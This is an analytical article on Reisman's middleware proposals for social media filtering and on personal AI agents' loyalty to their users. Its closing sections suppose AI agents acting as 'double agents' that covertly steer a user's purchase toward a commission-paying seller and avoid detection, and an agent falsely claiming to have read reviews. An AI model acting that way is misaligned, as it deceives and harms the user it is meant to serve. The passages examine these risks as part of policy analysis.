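Reisman's case for middleware starts from an economic difference between posting and filtering. Speakers and listeners look for each other, so a network becomes more useful as more people join. This network effect helps explain why a few platforms dominate. In his April 2021 essay, Reisman argues that filtering hardly benefits from it. A woman whose friends all leave Facebook loses much of her reason to be there, but if they only switch to a different filter, her own feed can stay as good as it was.

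He concludes that a government could break up a dominant platform by function instead of by size. The platform would keep storing and delivering everyone's posts, while separate companies competed to filter them. These companies could start with the platform's own filtering software and staff, divide its users among themselves, and then develop in different directions. He cites as a precedent the breakup of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, which separated local service from long-distance service and equipment supply. He would impose the split only on platforms above a certain size.

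Competition should also change what filters are designed to do. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it has a reason to favour posts that hold attention. Reisman thinks rules for the platform's own filter would always be "swimming against this tide". An independent filter has to please its users because they can switch to another. He compares this arrangement to the separation that publishers traditionally kept between editorial and advertising.

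How far that works depends on who pays for the filters. Reisman suggests user fees, backing from an established publisher, or a share of the platform's advertising revenue. But a filter that takes a share of advertising revenue also earns more when its users scroll for longer. Reisman (2021) reports in *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media* that Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a group that monitors technology companies, raised this objection. Reisman had already conceded in the essay that a split might only partly free filtering from advertising, and that regulators might have to push platforms towards charging users.

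The claim about network effects is also weaker than it looks. Reisman's reputation weighting depends on how large numbers of people react to posts, so a filter with data on a million people's reactions has an advantage over one with data on a thousand. Small filters could compete only if they had access to the same data, which raises a privacy problem that he discussed later.

### Circuit breakers for viral posts

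One person's filter can't stop a false rumour from spreading among people who use other filters. For this, Reisman borrows the circuit breaker from stock exchanges, which pause trading when prices move so fast that traders lose touch with reality. His version for social media would work roughly as follows:

1. Filters report a suspect post to the platform, or to a service that coordinates several platforms.
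2. The platform combines these reports with data on how fast the post is spreading.
3. Above a set threshold, the platform delays further sharing and signals the filters to rank the post lower.

The post stays up, and people have time to think before they share it. A specialised government agency would oversee the system. Reisman adds that users might be free to opt out of some or all of the warnings, which could defeat the purpose.

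Suppose each person who sees a rumour passes it on to 1.5 others on average, and the circuit breaker halves that to 0.75. If everyone takes part, each round of sharing is smaller than the last and the rumour dies out. If 40% of users opt out and mix evenly with everyone else, the average is 1.05 (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1.5), and the rumour keeps growing. The people who opt out would probably follow one another, so the rumour would spread even faster among them. A reliable circuit breaker would therefore have to override some users' choices, and a central authority would have to decide when.

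### Delegation and freedom of impression

In *Delegation, Or, The Twenty Nine Words That The Internet Forgot*, Reisman and Riley (2022) find some support for user control in existing law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is famous for shielding platforms from liability for what their users post, but they point to its statement of policy, which commits the United States to encouraging technologies that "maximize user control over what information is received" by people online. Chris Riley was then a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank.

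A statement of policy doesn't bind platforms, so Reisman and Riley also look to new legislation. The ACCESS Act, a Senate bill from 2019, would require platforms to let users authorise an outside service to manage their content and settings. This partly addresses the platforms' complaint that few users can say exactly which controls they want, because users would only have to choose an agent to handle the details. The bill was still pending in April 2024, but the European Union had by then enacted similar provisions in its Digital Markets Act.

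Reisman next turned to the principle behind user control, preferring to start from the listener's freedom of impression. In 2018, Renée DiResta had written that free speech is not the same as free reach, meaning a right to speak doesn't include a right to have a platform promote what you say. In *From Freedom of Speech and Reach to Freedom of Expression and Impression*, Reisman (2023) objects that "reach" is an advertiser's word and describes the matter from the speaker's side.

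The difference matters when a platform ranks someone's posts lower. Reisman argues that the same ranking can be legitimate or illegitimate depending on who chose it. If Twitter quietly lowers the ranking of a doctor who criticises a vaccine, she can reasonably complain that a company has silenced her. If ten thousand listeners choose filters that rank her lower, she may lose just as much of her audience, but she has no such complaint, because nobody has to listen to her. The argument is persuasive for people who choose their filters, but less so for someone who accepts a default and never learns what it hides.

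Reisman distinguishes three points at which a platform can intervene: it can block a post as it enters the network, add friction as people share it, or select what appears in each person's feed. He wants users or their agents to control selection, and he treats blocking as a last resort.

### Thought as a social process

In his April 2024 policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Reisman explains his emphasis on the listener by describing thought as a cycle. A person expresses a thought, other people and institutions respond, and their responses make an impression that leads to further thought. He calls these people and institutions the social mediation ecosystem, which includes the press, churches, unions, universities and the regulars at a coffee shop.

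For example, a parent might hear a rumour that a school is about to close and mention it to a neighbour, who asks a teacher, who knows that the council has only ordered a repair. The correction passes back through the neighbour to the parent, who knows whom to ask next time. On a large platform, the rumour can reach thousands of strangers before the teacher hears of it, and angry comments push it higher in their feeds.

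Reisman argues that social media posts spread from person to person, like gossip, only much faster and with less context. In his view, platforms and governments mistake this spread for amplification, as if each post were broadcast, and so they respond by removing posts. He therefore thinks the better remedy is to restore the influence of communities that people trust, for instance by letting those communities run ranking services.

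By October 2024 he had organised the theory around three "pillars": individual agency, social mediation and reputation. In a Tech Policy Press article, he argues that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. People who choose alone may choose badly, so communities offer them better options. Communities can become overbearing, so members need to be able to leave. Reputation helps people decide whom to trust, and they can switch to another reputation system if somebody games the one they use.

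These expectations are reasonable, but Reisman offers no data for them, and the pillars could just as easily reinforce one another in harmful ways. Members of a conspiracy group, for example, freely choose to join, discuss the news together, and may give the best reputations to the most extreme members.

### Echo chambers and extremists

The most common objection to middleware is that people will choose filters that tell them what they already believe. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan, then at Harvard, worried about "fragmentation by design". Even Fukuyama accepts part of the objection. In an October 2021 debate that Reisman moderated, which Hendrix (2021) transcribed in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*, Fukuyama said that a pro-Trump provider amplifying everything Trump says would inevitably appear. But he argued that the US Constitution protects false and hurtful speech, and that policy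 should aim only to stop platforms from artificially accelerating it.

Reisman's main reply compares a network to a tray of water. Water in an open tray sloshes in large waves, but dividers like those in an ice-cube tray keep the waves small. He argues that many separate filters would similarly keep a harmful post from spreading through a whole network, even if the filters were no better than today's and people picked them at random. This is plausible for mass panics but less reassuring about violent extremism, since a few dozen people using the same filter can do serious harm without anyone outside the group noticing.

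He also hopes that filters will show people "surprising validators", trusted members of their own group who disagree with the group on something. He cites some evidence from the Redirect Method, an experiment that showed potential Islamic State sympathisers videos by former members criticising the group. He also acknowledges that showing people opposing views can backfire, and the policy brief cites a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues on how it can increase polarisation. The messenger therefore seems to matter, but under Reisman's proposal people would have to choose a filter that challenges them, and the most committed extremists seem the least likely to do so.

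His view of the research has become more cautious. In 2023 he wrote that social media's role in creating echo chambers appeared to be "real, but narrow". A year later, in the policy brief, he wrote that both the mechanism and the impact were unclear and needed more structured study.

### Keller's four problems

Daphne Keller supports middleware, largely because it could reduce platforms' power over speech without violating the First Amendment. But in "Making Middleware Work" (*Journal of Democracy*, 2021), she set out four problems that supporters would have to solve. Reisman summarised them that August.

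The technical problem is that outside companies would have to process enormous amounts of platform data. Reisman answers that finance, online shopping and advertising already run on complex systems shared among many companies. He also points to Apple's App Store, which opened in 2008 with about 500 outside apps and grew far beyond expectations. Bluesky's user-built feeds are better evidence, but they don't show that middleware would work on Facebook, where many posts are private and the company controls access. They also don't show that most people would use it, given the usability barrier that Choi and Chandrasekharan still saw in 2025.

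Paying for middleware is a harder problem. At the 2021 debate, Fukuyama asked why middleware doesn't already exist if people want it so much, and answered that nobody has a financial incentive to provide it. He wasn't sure that NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, could survive in the long run. Reisman's replies rest mostly on what he expects to happen. He has proposed ways for users to pay, including FairPay, but has no working example of a filtering business that supports itself.

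The third problem is the cost of judging content. Facebook employed tens of thousands of moderators in dozens of languages, and a small filter provider could never match that. Providers could share a moderation service, but Keller warned that this might bring back the single standard that middleware was supposed to end. She also pointed to the Internet Content Rating Association, which had failed to attract outside curators about twenty years earlier, though it offered them no revenue. Reisman replies that large providers could afford to moderate well, while a careless small one would at worst mislead few people. Fukuyama's group came to favour leaving pornography, graphic violence and other less political material to the platforms, which would considerably reduce filter providers' costs.

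The last problem Keller raised is that a filter that reads a user's feed also reads posts by friends who never agreed to it. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had caused a scandal by obtaining Facebook data in much this way. Fukuyama suggested hiding private posts from the filters, but Keller pointed out that the filters could then do nothing about misinformation that friends share privately. Reisman's reputation weighting makes the privacy problem harder, because it requires data on who liked and shared what.

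Reisman (2023), in *How Third-Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy*, proposes two layers of middleware. A few accredited companies, which he calls data infomediaries, would hold the sensitive data under a legal duty to users. Many smaller filters would rank posts without access to that data. For example, a local newspaper's filter could send its ranking program to the data infomediary, which would run it on a reader's feed, including friends' private posts and reactions, and return only the order in which to show the posts.

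This is his most carefully worked-out reply, and it would also let small filters learn from as many reactions as large ones. But it is still only a design, and under it middleware would disperse the power to rank posts by concentrating the data about who reads and likes them. A handful of companies would hold private data from several platforms at once, which would make them attractive to hackers and governments. Someone would also have to accredit these companies and check the programs they run.

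### Whom does an AI agent serve?

An AI agent that answers questions and makes purchases has even more influence over its user than a feed does. In the policy brief, Reisman proposes personal AI agents that would represent people when dealing with the AI agents of companies and other institutions. He developed the idea with Richard Whitt of the GLIA Foundation, which promotes digital services that owe a duty to their users.

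Reisman and Whitt distinguish an agent's agenticity from its agentiality. In *Promoting Two Dimensions of AI Agency*, Whitt (2024) takes the idea of agenticity from OpenAI, which had used "agenticness" for how well a system can pursue complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. He credits his own foundation with defining "agentiality" as the degree to which an agent has real authority to represent its user. Whitt's slides date from February 2024, four months before the terms appear in Reisman's talk notes, so the vocabulary probably came from Whitt.

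In his notes, Reisman describes agentiality slightly differently, as a "faithful" relationship. An agent can have authority without being faithful, as when a client signs a valid contract with a broker who takes bribes. Whitt addresses this by adding legal duties. In *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), he warns that personal assistants without duties of care and loyalty may become "double agents" that claim to represent the user while secretly working for someone else.

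Shopping is an obvious case. *AI double agents* quotes a friend of Berens who asks whether manufacturers will pay AI agents for preferential treatment, as they already pay for search advertising. Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her a dishwasher. It finds three, and two of the sellers pay the agent's provider a commission.

| Dishwasher | Worth to her | Price | Her gain | Commission to the provider |
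|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $650 | $500 | $150 | $0 |
| B | $620 | $520 | $100 | $40 |
| C | $500 | $550 | −$50 | $70 |

A faithful agent buys A. An agent that serves its provider might buy B rather than C, because she would regret buying C and stop using the agent. She gets a decent dishwasher and never learns that A would have left her $50 better off. A less capable unfaithful agent might have bought C and exposed its unfaithfulness. Greater capability can therefore make an unfaithful agent harder to catch, which is a good reason to consider capability and faithfulness separately.

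An independent agent that charged her $10 and took no commissions would still leave her $40 better off than B. But she would see the $10 fee and not the $50 loss, so she might choose the free agent anyway. Middleware has the same payment problem. The retailer could also refuse to deal with outside agents, much as platforms have refused to open their feeds.

In *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’*, Reisman (2025) wants regulators to tackle both obstacles by ensuring that AI systems put their users first, even against the interests of the companies that provide them, and by supporting open connections between agents. He also wants common technical protocols, competitive markets, and users who demand loyal tools. If the United States doesn't act, he hopes that other countries will build and spread such tools. This July piece was the latest on the Foundation for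 American Innovation's list of his articles, as archived in October 2025.

He applies the same test to government. An AI system might help a town's residents understand a budget and find a compromise, but a budget wouldn't be democratic just because the AI had calculated that it was the best one. Reisman thinks legitimacy comes from how people reach a decision, so AI should assist their deliberation and never replace it.

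### Loyalty and alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and Reisman is mainly concerned with whose intentions they follow. In the December 2024 article that the Foundation for American Innovation lists as *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, he and Whitt say that work on alignment, safety and guardrails raises important issues but needs to focus on the threat to human freedom. They propose that many agents each serve their own users faithfully and negotiate a "broader alignment" among themselves. They reject the idea that a developer could align one system to serve everybody's interests.

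Control does deserve separate attention. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard's report for the Open Markets Institute, asks the same question as Reisman and also treats control as distinct from alignment. But solving one doesn't solve the other. The independent shopping agent could take no commissions, owe its user a legal duty of loyalty, and still misunderstand what she wanted or claim to have read reviews it never opened. In the 2025 article, Reisman calls for "verifiably trustworthy" agents without explaining how anyone would verify them.

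A personal agent may also not be fully independent. In his 2024 talk notes, Reisman gives the example of a small model on an Apple device that works with larger central ones. Such an agent could inherit the faults of a model that neither the user nor the agent's provider controls.

Perfectly loyal AI agents would cause their own problems, because they would also serve fraudsters. Reisman wants agents to be "responsible" as well as loyal, and expects negotiation and community influence to restrain them. This relies heavily on bargaining, in which people with more capable agents would probably get better terms.
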